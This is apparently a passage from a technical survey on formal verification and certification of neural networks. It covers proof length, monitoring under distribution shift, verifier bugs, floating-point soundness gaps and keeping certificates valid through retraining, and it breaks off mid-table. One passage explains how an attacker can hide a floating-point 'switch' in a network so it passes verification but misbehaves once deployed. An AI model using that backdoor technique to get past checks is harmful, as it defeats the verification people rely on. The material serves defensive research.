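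The proofs use this mechanism to group inputs. Attention forms a weighted average, so if the network is right on certain simpler sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on every mixture of them. A program checks the simpler sequences and counts only the inputs they cover as correct. The length of the proof is roughly the number of operations in that check. The averages over 151 trained networks were:

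| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Check the simpler sequences | about 2^25 | 95.31% |
| Also simplify the network's internal calculations | about 2^21 | 70.2% |

The shortest proofs replace parts of the network with simple approximations. Each approximation is close, but the proof has to allow for all the small errors combining in the worst possible way, as interval bounds do. Gross and colleagues found that the bounds were tighter for networks that matched the approximations more closely.

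Later work extends the method to other small networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) bounds the error in an explanation of one nonlinear layer without running the layer on every input. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but almost no accuracy for about half. Many of those networks did not work the way the explanation assumed, so a failed proof can be a sign that the explanation is wrong.

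Random sampling is a harder baseline for a proof to beat than testing every input. If a network answers 459 random inputs correctly, we can be 99% confident that its accuracy is at least 99%, and a network that is right 99.92% of the time will pass that test about two times in three. This lower bound is better than the 95.31% that the proof gives, and it requires no understanding of the network. The proof's advantage is that its bound has no chance of being wrong.

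Sampling works poorly when failures are very rare, because 10,000 cases will probably contain no example of a failure that happens once in a million. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a research agenda that aims to outperform it. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate a network's average output from its weights by tracking the approximate distribution of values at each layer. With the same amount of computation, their estimates sometimes had a mean squared error over 100 times lower than sampling's. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method can sometimes estimate probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling can usefully estimate. The method does not guarantee a limit on its error for any one network, and the networks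 had random weights. Trained networks are likely to be harder, because training gives their weights structure that the method does not yet handle.

### When the data change

Every statistical guarantee above assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose the inputs to the example network, at first spread evenly over the square, shift so that x2 always lies between 0.37 and 0.40. The error rate rises from 0.4% to about 17%, although the network and the correct labels have not changed. A certificate of at most 5% error no longer applies. For a guardrail model, a new system prompt or a change in what users ask can invalidate a certificate in the same way.

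Robustness certificates for individual inputs stay true when the data changes, because they don't depend on where the inputs come from. But certified accuracy on the test set can no longer be assumed to hold for new inputs. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021) tested smoothed classifiers on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and found much weaker certified robustness, especially for corruptions that vary smoothly across the image.

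Some guarantees allow for a limited shift. If every input moves by at most ε and keeps its label, accuracy can't fall below the original population's robust accuracy at radius ε. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the loss of accuracy in terms of the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. Someone still has to justify a limit on that distance, which is difficult for changes such as a new camera or a new kind of customer.

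Labelled data from actual use can show when a guarantee has lapsed. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, compute an upper bound on the original error rate and, after each new labelled case, a lower bound on the average error rate since release. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance, the monitor raises an alarm. Repeatedly checking an ordinary confidence interval would eventually give a false alarm, so the monitor uses a confidence sequence, which is valid at all times simultaneously.

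Suppose the original error is at most 4.5%, the tolerance is 1 percentage point, and the true error rises to 10% on release. Detecting this with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 1,100 labelled cases for a single check planned in advance, and more for continuous checking. A later shift takes longer to show up in the average. If the error rises to 10% after the model has handled 10,000 labelled cases with 3% errors, the average doesn't reach the 5.5% limit until more than 5,000 further cases have arrived.

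Once an alarm shows that the old certificate is no longer reliable, the developer needs a fresh labelled sample from the new distribution to compute a new one. Zhu and colleagues point out that, because the model was chosen before that sample existed, the penalty for its complexity disappears and only a Hoeffding margin remains. With 10,000 new cases and β = 1%, that margin is again 1.5 points, provided the distribution has stopped changing.

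True labels often arrive late or require expert work. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) addresses monitoring without any true labels, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines predicted labels with a smaller number of true ones. A monitor that uses no true labels can miss a shift that makes the model and the estimates of its error wrong in the same way.

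## From a valid certificate to a safe system

A developer says that a classifier is certified, and a customer concludes that the system using it is safe. That conclusion needs six further premises:

1. The verifier made no mistake.
2. The network that runs is the network the verifier analysed.
3. Real changes to the input stay inside the specified set.
4. The certified inputs are representative of the inputs met in use.
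5. The answer that the certificate protects is correct.
6. Nobody changes the network afterwards.

### Mistakes in the verifier

An algorithm can be sound on paper while the program that implements it has bugs. Ladner and colleagues list the penalised answers in the regular track of the 2026 verification competition:

| Tool | Penalised answers | Accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
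| NeuralSAT | 94 | 1,639 |
| nnenum | 58 | 683 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 544 |
| ACT | 10 | 799 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 204 |
| CORA | 1 | 878 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1,982 |

The other five tools, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

Some of these penalties were for missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs. Agate is an early prototype, and its developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that outputs counterexamples. α,β-CROWN's one penalty was on an instance that no tool settled. Since unrefuted proofs count as correct, the penalty must have been for an invalid counterexample. For NeuralSAT, 86 of the 94 penalties were on the safeNLP benchmark, and the published counts don't separate false proofs from missing or invalid counterexamples. If all 94 were false proofs, they would be about 5% of the proofs NeuralSAT claimed.

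Counterexamples are hard to judge when the margin is close to zero. Earlier competitions allowed a counterexample to miss the specification's limits by a small tolerance, which could make a true property look false. At a radius of 0.62, the example network is robust around (1, 1), with a lowest margin of 0.01. A checker that tolerated inputs 0.01 outside the square would accept (1, 0.37), where the margin is −0.01, and would penalise every tool with a correct proof.

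Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output in one fixed software environment. If the output shows a violation only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample against tools that reported a proof.

Even with good rules, a false proof can go unnoticed. In 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in the vision transformer benchmark, and no other tool could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 2026 result of 200 proofs out of 200 was on the same benchmark.

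Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, addressed this by building networks with known failures that are very hard to find:

1. They picked a random input with a label, and a second point near the edge of the allowed region around it.
2. They trained the network to misclassify the second point, but only by a tiny margin, because a larger one would help attacks find it.
3. At the same time, they trained the network to answer correctly on attacked inputs. They kept reusing the attacks from the last 300 rounds, because correcting one point tended to break others.
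4. They discarded any planted failure that strong attacks could find. These included PGD with 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, as well as AutoAttack.

In 26 small networks, 206 planted failures remained after this filter. Zhou and colleagues examined two networks and found that they gave the correct answer again at average distances of only 0.0003 and 0.0007 from the planted points. The allowed regions had radii of 0.5 and 0.2, respectively.

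A verifier that reports a proof for one of these instances must have a bug. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave ten false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29, and PyRAT gave none. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, a library that both use to compute bounds. It mishandled average pooling, a layer that replaces each window of values with its average, by assuming that the windows never overlap or leave gaps. The library's developers have fixed the bug. Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may share code.

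Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 competition's version of the benchmark, in which every instance had a counterexample, so developers knew in advance that any proof would be wrong. The 2026 version also includes properties that are true. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, proved 14 of the 60 instances in the 2026 version and found counterexamples for 45. Vibecheck, from a different team, also proved 14 and found counterexamples for 39. SuperSimple, which searches only with PGD, found no counterexamples.

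### Proofs that a second program can check

Testing can expose bugs in a verifier but can't rule them out. A better remedy is for the verifier to output a proof that a much simpler program can check. For the example network in the square of radius 0.5, the proof could consist of the two cases used earlier, with the input limits that each one relies on. In the case x1 ≥ x2, the margin is 2·x2 − 0.75, which is at least 0.25 because x2 ≥ 0.5.

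The checker uses exact fractions to confirm that the two cases cover the square and that the arithmetic is right. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose the cases, although that search accounts for most of the complicated code. A bug in the search may waste time or leave a property unproved, but the checker will reject a false proof.

Zhou and colleagues note that existing work on such proofs is tied to a particular verifier and can't be used to test most others. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring tools to supply proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition. One obstacle is the size of the proofs, since branch and bound can produce thousands of cases, each with its own list of inequalities. The checker also can't detect whether the verifier was given the wrong network or the wrong property.

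### The network that runs

A proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the program that runs. Computers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 when computed from left to right, because 2^53 + 1 needs more digits than the format keeps and is rounded to 2^53. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. Graphics processors divide long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so the same network can give slightly different scores for the same input.

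In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that a verifier can be right about a network computed in exact arithmetic but wrong about the same network once deployed. Careful rounding inside the verifier doesn't solve this. For the sum above, a verifier that uses intervals and subtracts first gives a bound of exactly 1, which is mathematically correct, but a device that adds from left to right outputs 0.

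An attacker can use this difference as a hidden switch. Suppose the attacker adds the term 2·(s − 1) to the example network's margin, where s is the sum above. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the term is zero and every certificate still holds. On the left-to-right device s is 0, so the margin at (1, 1) falls from 1.25 to −0.75. Szász and colleagues built networks with switches that respond to the order or precision of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

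Without sabotage, rounding usually changes scores very little, so it mainly threatens certificates whose proved margin is close to zero. As with Lipschitz certificates, the remedy is to allow for a proved limit on the rounding error. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Additions are then exact in any order unless a number grows too large, and the remaining rounding errors have a known limit.

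Quantisation, which stores parameters with fewer digits to save memory, makes larger changes. The example network's lowest margin in the square of radius 0.6 is 0.05. If a device can store only multiples of 0.1, class B's score of 0.75 might become 0.8. The margin at (0.4, 0.4) is then zero, so the certificate no longer holds. A network needs a new proof after quantisation or further training.

Verifying the actual program code would be safest. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an error this could catch. The function x/(|x| + 1), a common substitute for smooth nonlinear functions, never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.9374999 at a slightly larger x. So even if a proof shows that a network's output always rises with its input in exact arithmetic,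 the program's output could sometimes fall.

Eight general software verifiers, tested on 912 pieces of neural-network code with known correct verdicts, gave the right verdict for 11% on average and the wrong one for 3%, so about one in five of their definite answers was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Developers therefore have to choose between tools that handle useful networks but idealise the arithmetic, and tools that model the arithmetic but rarely reach an answer.

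### Changes outside the norm ball

A certificate at radius ε doesn't cover a change larger than ε, even if nobody would notice it. Suppose a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels shows a vertical edge between a light wall and a dark door that differ by 0.5 in every colour value. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel changes 96 values by 0.5 each. The ℓ∞ distance is 0.5, about 16 times the usual radius of 8/255. The ℓ2 distance is 4.9, about 35 times the radius of 36/255 that papers on Lipschitz networks often use.

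Brightening is another example. Adding 10/255 to every value makes the picture about 4% brighter. This change is easy to overlook, but it puts the picture outside the ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 and at an ℓ2 distance of 2.2 from the original.

Attackers can choose such changes deliberately. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual norm-based certificates are unlikely to cover attacks that rotate or shift an image. The Shadow Attack described earlier also produces images that lie outside the ball but look harmless.

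Proofs can also cover rotations, shifts and brightness changes when a few numbers describe the change, as with the camera movements in the MetaRoom benchmark. But each additional proof covers only the changes that someone specified, so an attacker can look for a kind that nobody included.

### New inputs and wrong answers

Certified test images are good evidence about new inputs only if both come from the same distribution. A system can avoid relying on the test set by computing a certificate for each input as it arrives. This takes one ordinary run of a Lipschitz network, but can take minutes with branch and bound. The system could then refer inputs without a certificate to a person. For the competition's CNN-7 at 2/255, that could be up to a third of all images.

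Such a certificate still doesn't show that the answer is right or that the input is unaltered. A certified radius is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different answer. Cullen and colleagues object to the common description of it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If an attacker has already changed the input, the nearest input with a different answer may be one that the network classifies correctly.

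In the example network, an attacked input can have a larger certified radius than the original. The point (1, 0.5) belongs to class A and has a margin of 0.25. The margin changes at most twice as fast as the input in the ℓ∞ norm, so the certified radius is 0.125. An attacker moves the point to (1, 0.2), where the margin is −0.35 and the network misclassifies it as B. A user who sees only the attacked input gets this wrong answer with a certified radius of 0.175, which is larger than the original's.

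Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked inputs may often have smaller certificates, because they tend to be near a boundary, but stress that no theory guarantees this. They argue that the only reliable signal for a user is a missing certificate. They also warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where no successful attack exists. Someone who knows the radius at (1, 1) can skip every smaller change and search just beyond that radius. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. An attacker who has the parameters could run a verifier anyway, so hiding certificates helps most when outsiders can only query the model.

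When the input space is small enough, a proof can cover all of it, so the certified inputs don't need to be representative of the rest. One of the competition's benchmarks, cersyve, does this for control systems described by two to six numbers, such as position and speed. Its specifications cover every state within stated limits. They require that any state the network labels safe satisfies the safety constraints, and that the system never moves from such a state to one outside the safe set. Three tools settled all 12 instances, proving six and finding counterexamples for the other six. These proofs don't depend on a sample of test points or on labels from people, but they require an accurate model of how the system moves.

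### What a limited proof is worth

Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's certificates may provide "more security theater than actual security", especially for users who miss these distinctions. A company that believes its model is certified against attack may see no need for other protection. This is a prediction about how people will behave, and settling it would require evidence from real deployments.

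Ladner and colleagues are more favourable, calling formal guarantees essential in safety-critical applications. Even Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the main advantage of a certificate, that it doesn't depend on which attack someone uses.

The criticism is therefore strongest when "certified" appears without a radius or a list of assumptions. It gives developers a reason to keep other safeguards and report what the proof leaves out, but not to prefer an equally accurate network without a proof. safeNLP's designers suggest a suitably modest use for their verified networks, as filters that check inputs before they reach a larger language system. A proof about the filter can be useful even though nobody can prove much about the larger system.

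### Guarantees for AI systems as wholes

A wider dispute concerns proofs about what an AI system does in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue for such proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach combines a mathematical model of how the system affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof people can audit. The cersyve problems have the same structure on a very small scale, with equations of motion as the model.

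In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. In his view, the most serious threats from AI involve biology, human behaviour and other subjects too complex to model well enough. He adds that even a good model would need precise data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect.

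Supporters can reply that the model doesn't have to be exact. A proof based on it is still valid if the model allows for everything that could happen, even if it also allows for some things that couldn't. Interval bounds work this way. Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for uncertainty in the model and for guarantees that limit the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. But a model broad enough to include everything people might do would probably also include disasters that no verifier could exclude, so the proof would fail even for a safe system.

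The approach looks most promising for systems whose environments engineers already model well, such as aircraft controllers and power grids. For a general-purpose assistant that talks to millions of people, nobody has a model of its effects that could support such a proof. Verification can still check narrower properties of the surrounding software, such as whether the assistant can make a payment without a person's approval.

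## What retraining does to a certificate

A certificate is a proof about one set of parameter values, so it no longer applies once those values change. In the example network, the proof for the square of radius 0.5 around (1, 1) uses the formula 2·x2 − 0.75 for the margin wherever x1 ≥ x2. That formula is correct only while the weight on the second hidden neuron is −1. If the weight changes to −v, with v greater than 1, the lowest margin in the square is 1.25 − v.

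Suppose retraining moves v to 1.2. The lowest margin is now 0.05, so the property still holds, but the old proof no longer establishes it. If v moves to 1.3, the margin at (1.5, 0.5) is −0.05 and the property is false. Tests can easily miss this change, because every input with x1 ≤ x2, including (1, 1), gets the same scores as before.

Pham and Sun observed the same effect in 42 ACAS Xu networks with proofs of property 3, which rules out "clear of conflict" for a head-on intruder. They retrained these networks on data from a different kind of encounter. Average accuracy barely changed, from 89.6% to 89.3%, but five of the 42 lost their proof.

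When retraining a network, a developer can verify the new network from scratch, reuse parts of the old proof, or guide the training so that the old proof is likely to still hold. Verifying from scratch is always valid, but it repeats the full computation, which can take days, after every update.

### Reusing the old search

Branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases, leaves behind a tree of the splits it made. Each split concerns the sign of one neuron's input. A retrained network has the same neurons, so the same splits still divide its inputs into cases that cover everything. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN that starts the new proof from the old tree:

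1. Measure how much each split raised the lower bound in the old proof.
2. Remove the splits that helped little, along with one of the two branches below each.
3. Compute new bounds for the cases at the ends of the remaining branches.
4. If a case stays open, split it further, favouring neurons whose splits worked well before.

IVAN keeps the division into cases but recomputes the bound for each case. An unsuitable division can therefore waste time but can't lead to a false proof. In the example, a verifier that starts afresh computes three bounds, one for the whole square and one for each half. IVAN computes only the two for the halves. At v = 1.2 these are 0.05 and 0.25, which prove the property again. At v = 1.3 one of them is −0.05, and the counterexample at (1.5, 0.5) confirms that the property is false.

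Skipping the intermediate cases can save at most about half the work, since a tree with n final cases has n − 1 intermediate ones. Larger savings come from removing poor splits. In IVAN's best result, removing them reduced the tree from 345 cases to 28. Only 14 of those needed a new bound, and the proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5.

That is a 43-fold speed-up, but the average was 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. These averages are for quantised networks, whose weights Ugare and colleagues had rounded to 16-bit or 8-bit integers. On the image networks, 16-bit rounding gave speed-ups of 1.9 to 4.4 times, and the coarser 8-bit rounding gave 1.3 to 2.0 times.

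They also changed every weight at random. With changes of 2%, IVAN was 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast as verifying from scratch, but with changes of 10% it was slower on four of the five networks. They argue that even the 2% change alters a network more than quantisation or fine-tuning usually does. That may be true of light fine-tuning, but these experiments tested no retrained networks, and a network that learns several new classes probably changes much more.

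IVAN's speed-ups were also measured against a verifier that solved a linear program for each case on an ordinary processor. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) treats combining proof reuse with techniques designed for verification from scratch as an open question. IVAN's savings may therefore not multiply the speed of a tool like α,β-CROWN.

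Retraining often makes properties false, and the quickest way to show this is to find a counterexample. In *Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the search tree from the earlier verification to guess where one might be. Their tool, Olive, prioritises cases that lie deep in the tree and had low bounds. They tested it on 1,445 problems from networks altered by quantisation or pruning, which removes weights. Olive was clearly faster than IVAN on problems with a counterexample and about equally fast on the rest.

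*Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2023) presents DeepInc, which applies a similar idea to Reluplex. For every case that the old search ruled out, DeepInc tightens the limits on the variables under the new weights and checks whether they still lead to a contradiction. If they don't, it searches that case again. On five ACAS Xu networks with random weight changes of up to 5%, DeepInc was faster than starting afresh in 81% of tests and took half as long in total. Between 86% and 89% of the old case proofs carried over.

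However, none of those random changes affected whether a property held. The retraining that broke five of 42 aircraft proofs was evidently a harder test, even though it hardly affected accuracy.

Despite its similar title, *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, in which the network stays the same but the question changes, for instance when a user searches for the largest radius at which an image is robust. If a combination of neuron signs contains no counterexample at radius 0.5, it contains none at 0.4 either, so the verifier can save that fact as a lemma and reuse it. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) also reuses work between questions about one network, but it saves case splits, as IVAN does.

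A lemma of this kind may be false after retraining. In the example with v = 1, the square contains no counterexample in which the second neuron is active. With v = 1.3 it contains one, at (1.5, 0.5), and a verifier that reused the old lemma would miss it.

### Steering training so that the proof survives

Proof reuse speeds up finding out that a property has failed, but does not prevent the failure. Pham and Sun tried to prevent it, using certificates that list a range of values for every neuron. The ranges in one layer must follow from those in the layer before, and the ranges of the final scores must imply the property. For one MNIST image of a 1, for example, the score for 0 lies between −3.70 and −3.45 and the score for 1 between 2.58 and 2.76.

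Their method uses these ranges during and after training:

1. Draw a few random inputs from each certified region, label them with the old network's answers, and add them to the new training data.
2. Add a penalty to the loss. For a training input inside a certified region, the penalty applies when neurons leave their stored ranges and grows with the distance. For any other input it is zero.
3. After each pass through the training data, check whether each layer's ranges still follow from those of the layer before. If not, run the verifier again and store the new ranges if it succeeds.
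4. If the verifier fails, adjust the biases of the neurons that have left their ranges.
5. If no bias works, widen the ranges in a way that still implies the property, and try again.

The samples and the penalty make the property likely to still hold after retraining, but the guarantee comes from the checks that follow. The method uses only five samples for each aircraft network and ten per certificate elsewhere, because too many artificial inputs could distort the training. When the network also gains new neurons, a second penalty discourages changes to the old parameters. Unlike elastic weight consolidation, it weights them all equally.

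The bias adjustment in step 4 is simple arithmetic. A neuron computes w·x + b, and its certificate requires the result to stay between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The bias must therefore satisfy

l − min(w·x) ≤ b ≤ u − max(w·x),

where the minimum and maximum are over the stored ranges of the layer before. If such values exist, the method picks the one in the middle.

On the square of radius 0.25 around (1, 1), interval bounds put the example network's first neuron between 1.5 and 2.5, its second between 0 and 0.5, and the margin between 0.25 and 1.75. If retraining raises v from 1 to 3, the margin at (1.25, 0.75) becomes −0.25, so the property is false. Without the constant term, the new interval bounds on the margin are 0 and 2.5. No constant can restore the stored limits of 0.25 and 1.75, because it would have to be at least 0.25 and at most −0.75.

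But robustness doesn't require an upper limit on the margin. The method's default step is to double that limit, here to 3.5, which allows any constant from 0.25 to 1. The middle value, 0.625, restores the property but also changes the network's output at (0, 0) from B to A. A bias affects every input, so repairing one region can introduce errors elsewhere.

Pham and Sun needed this repair for only one aircraft network, whose accuracy fell from 86.2% to 85.2%. Larger widening steps reduced its accuracy much more.

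In the main comparison, an MNIST network was trained on the digits 0 to 4, certified around 25 test images, and retrained on 5 to 9. The same was done for CIFAR-10 with five classes at a time. The table gives how many properties still had a proof after retraining and the accuracy on old and new data together.

| Retraining method | ACAS Xu, of 42 | MNIST, of 25 | CIFAR-10, of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
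| Ordinary | 37 (89.3%) | 0 (46.9%) | 0 (37.0%) |
| With samples only | 41 (89.5%) | 25 (75.3%) | 25 (29.6%) |
| With a fifth of the old data | 42 (90.8%) | 23 (93.0%) | 4 (46.8%) |
| Full method | 42 (89.4%) | 25 (74.7%) | 25 (33.0%) |
| Full method and a fifth of the old data | 42 (90.7%) | 25 (93.2%) | 25 (39.8%) |

The full method kept all 92 properties, but using the samples alone kept 91. This is partly because the radii were tiny, so keeping the certificates required little more than continuing to classify 25 images correctly. At larger radii, ten random samples would reveal much less about the worst point in a region, and the penalty and repairs would probably matter more.

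Old training data preserved accuracy much better than the samples did, but on CIFAR-10 it kept only four of the 25 proofs. Ordinary training images rarely fall inside the certified regions, so they do little to protect those regions. The verifier was incomplete, so some of the other 21 properties may still have been true.

A fourth network, which predicted people's incomes, kept all ten of its fairness properties under every method, including ordinary retraining. Pham and Sun suggest that certificates are most at risk when the new data differ greatly from the old, which fits all four results. Their full method added little training time, taking 7 minutes 57 seconds on CIFAR-10 compared with 7 minutes 26 seconds for ordinary retraining.

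### Five stages of training, 25 certificates

Real systems may go through many updates, so Pham and Sun also trained an MNIST network on one pair of digits at a time, starting with 0 and 1. After the first stage they certified it around 25 images of those two digits. They then retrained it four times, adding neurons each time.

| Digits learned so far | Ordinary retraining | Full method | Full method and a fifth of the old data |
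|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.1% | 91.1% | 97.8% |
| 6 | 30.9% | 60.1% | 93.7% |
| 8 | 24.6% | 44.8% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 19.5% | 34.2% | 89.5% |

Ordinary retraining lost all 25 certificates at the first update. The full method kept all of them to the end, with or without old data, but without old data its final accuracy was only 34.2%. In that case, the network classified the newest digits, 8 and 9, correctly more than 95% of the time, but its accuracy on every digit from 2 to 7 was 0%.

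Those six digits had no certificates and no samples, so nothing protected them. Accuracy on the certified digits fell to 64.4% for 0 and 78.1% for 1, although every certificate for them was still valid. MNIST's test set contains 2,115 images of 0 and 1, and the certificates covered the neighbourhoods of only 25, so they did not guarantee that the network could recognise either digit in general.

Pham and Sun note that new data may come with new properties, and that certifying these would protect more of the digits. This would probably help, since digits with certificates did much better than those without. But each new certificate also restricts later training. They acknowledge that the restrictions can accumulate until accuracy is too low or the properties conflict, and users then have to train a new model from scratch.

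The trade-off between accuracy and keeping certificates is clearer on CIFAR-10. After five stages with a fifth of the old data, ordinary training reached 45.8% accuracy but kept only eight of 25 certificates. The full method kept all 25 but reached only 33.8% accuracy.

A developer who reports surviving certificates should therefore also report accuracy on each old task. Measuring this accuracy takes far less data than replay. Thirty stored images of the digits 2 to 7, used only for testing, would have been enough to expose the failure on MNIST.

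### When updates arrive faster than proofs

The samples and the penalty also work for large networks, but the verification step has the same limits as other verification methods. If a model learns while in use, verification must also keep up with its updates, because the proof for one version may finish only after several newer versions exist.

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, propose that after every update, the system must prove the property again before it uses the network's output. If the property doesn't hold, the system stops until someone repairs the network.

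Researchers tested whether reusing the old proof's division of the input region speeds up verification after a network is updated. They used a small network that predicts a person's movements for a robot, and verified that the predicted speeds and accelerations stay within reasonable limits. Verification from scratch took an average of 11.55 seconds per update. Reusing the old division reduced this to 3.90 seconds.

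Wei and Liu further reduced the average time to 0.43 seconds by replacing each weight with a small interval around its current value and computing bounds that hold for every network within those intervals. The bounds remain valid without recomputation as long as later updates keep the weights inside their intervals. When a weight leaves its interval, the system has to build new intervals, which it can do in the background. If only the last layer changes, the system can also store the bounds for the earlier layers, which reduces the average to 0.12 seconds.

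Both methods usually left part of the input region unproved. The fast method covered 93.1% of the region on average, and verification from scratch covered 93.7%. Under the strict rule, the robot would have had to stop whenever the proof was incomplete.

Verification also takes longer for larger inputs. For an image classifier, the same techniques reduced the average time from 74.8 seconds to 7.8. If that network changed once per second, the system could verify only every eighth version. Meanwhile, it could use the last certified version, which would be 8 to 16 seconds old. This delay may be harmless for a photo archive, but it would defeat the purpose of a robot that adapts to the person in front of it.

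Wider weight intervals let each proof cover more updates, but they also loosen the bounds. Wei and Liu found that intervals of about five times the largest single update were a good compromise for their small network. Once the bounds are too loose to prove anything, the system has to limit the updates.

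## Proving a property for every model an update could reach

Wei and Liu built new weight intervals whenever an update moved the weights outside the old ones. A developer can instead prove the property for one set of parameter values, called a safe parameter region, and keep every later update inside it. The guarantee then holds regardless of the new data or training algorithm, because the proof covers every model in the region.

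The simplest region is a box, in which each parameter may move from its certified value by at most ρ. After every training step, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left its range back to the nearest limit. PGD uses the same kind of projection to keep an altered image within the allowed radius.

### An allowance for the example network

Suppose later training changes only the example network's two output weights and its bias, whose certified values are 1, −1 and −0.75. At (1, 1) the hidden neurons output 2 and 0. If each of the three parameters can move by ρ, the lowest margin at that point is

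2(1 − ρ) − (0.75 + ρ) = 1.25 − 3ρ.

The answer at (1, 1) is therefore safe for any ρ below 0.417.

Protecting every input within 0.25 of (1, 1) leaves less room. The worst input is (1.25, 0.75), where the neurons output 2 and 0.5, so the lowest margin is

2(1 − ρ) − 0.5(1 + ρ) − (0.75 + ρ) = 0.75 − 3.5ρ.

Interval bounds are lower still, because they combine the first neuron's lowest output, 1.5, with the second neuron's highest, 0.5.

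| Property to keep | Lowest margin | Proved for ρ below |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) correct | 1.25 − 3ρ | 0.417 |
| All inputs within 0.25 correct, exact calculation | 0.75 − 3.5ρ | 0.214 |
| All inputs within 0.25 correct, intervals | 0.25 − 3ρ | 0.083 |

Now suppose a new task requires the network to put the point (1, 0.6) in class B. The neurons output 1.6 and 0.4 there, and the margin for class A is 0.45. Moving each parameter by ρ lowers that margin by at most 3ρ, so the network can learn the point only if ρ is above 0.15. An allowance of 0.2 would be enough, and the exact calculation shows that it is safe. But the interval proof certifies allowances only up to 0.083, and training inside that smaller box would leave the new point in class A.

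Giving the three parameters different allowances doesn't solve this. Even if the first weight gets the entire allowance that the interval proof permits, the margin at (1, 0.6) falls by only 0.27, so learning the point requires a tighter verifier.

### Nested boxes

Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*, built a continual learning method, InterContiNet, on such boxes. The parameter values that work well for a task usually form an irregular shape, and finding where several of these shapes overlap is NP-hard. For boxes, it only takes a comparison of their limits. InterContiNet makes this even simpler by placing the box for each new task inside the box for the previous one:

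1. Train the midpoints of the parameter intervals with the ordinary loss, keeping them inside the previous box.
2. Freeze the midpoints and give each parameter the widest interval that still fits in the previous box.
3. Shrink the intervals until the worst-case accuracy over the whole box reaches a chosen fraction of the current accuracy.

Interval arithmetic bounds the score of each class. An image counts as correct only if the lower bound for its class is above the upper bound for every other class.

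In one experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a data set of small clothing images, the network reached 95.3% accuracy on its first task. With the fraction set at 95%, its accuracy on that task cannot fall below 0.95 × 95.3%, or about 90.5%, whatever it learns later. Actual accuracy was often far above the guaranteed minimum. With a fraction of 5%, the guarantee was almost worthless, but accuracy on the first task stayed above 90% throughout the run. Wołczyk and colleagues caution that further training could have lowered it.

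The results below are average accuracies after all five stages of Split MNIST. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs on the new images, but it provides no guarantee.

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.5% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0% | 76.9% | 18.9% |
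| LwF | 97.0% | 82.8% | 49.4% |
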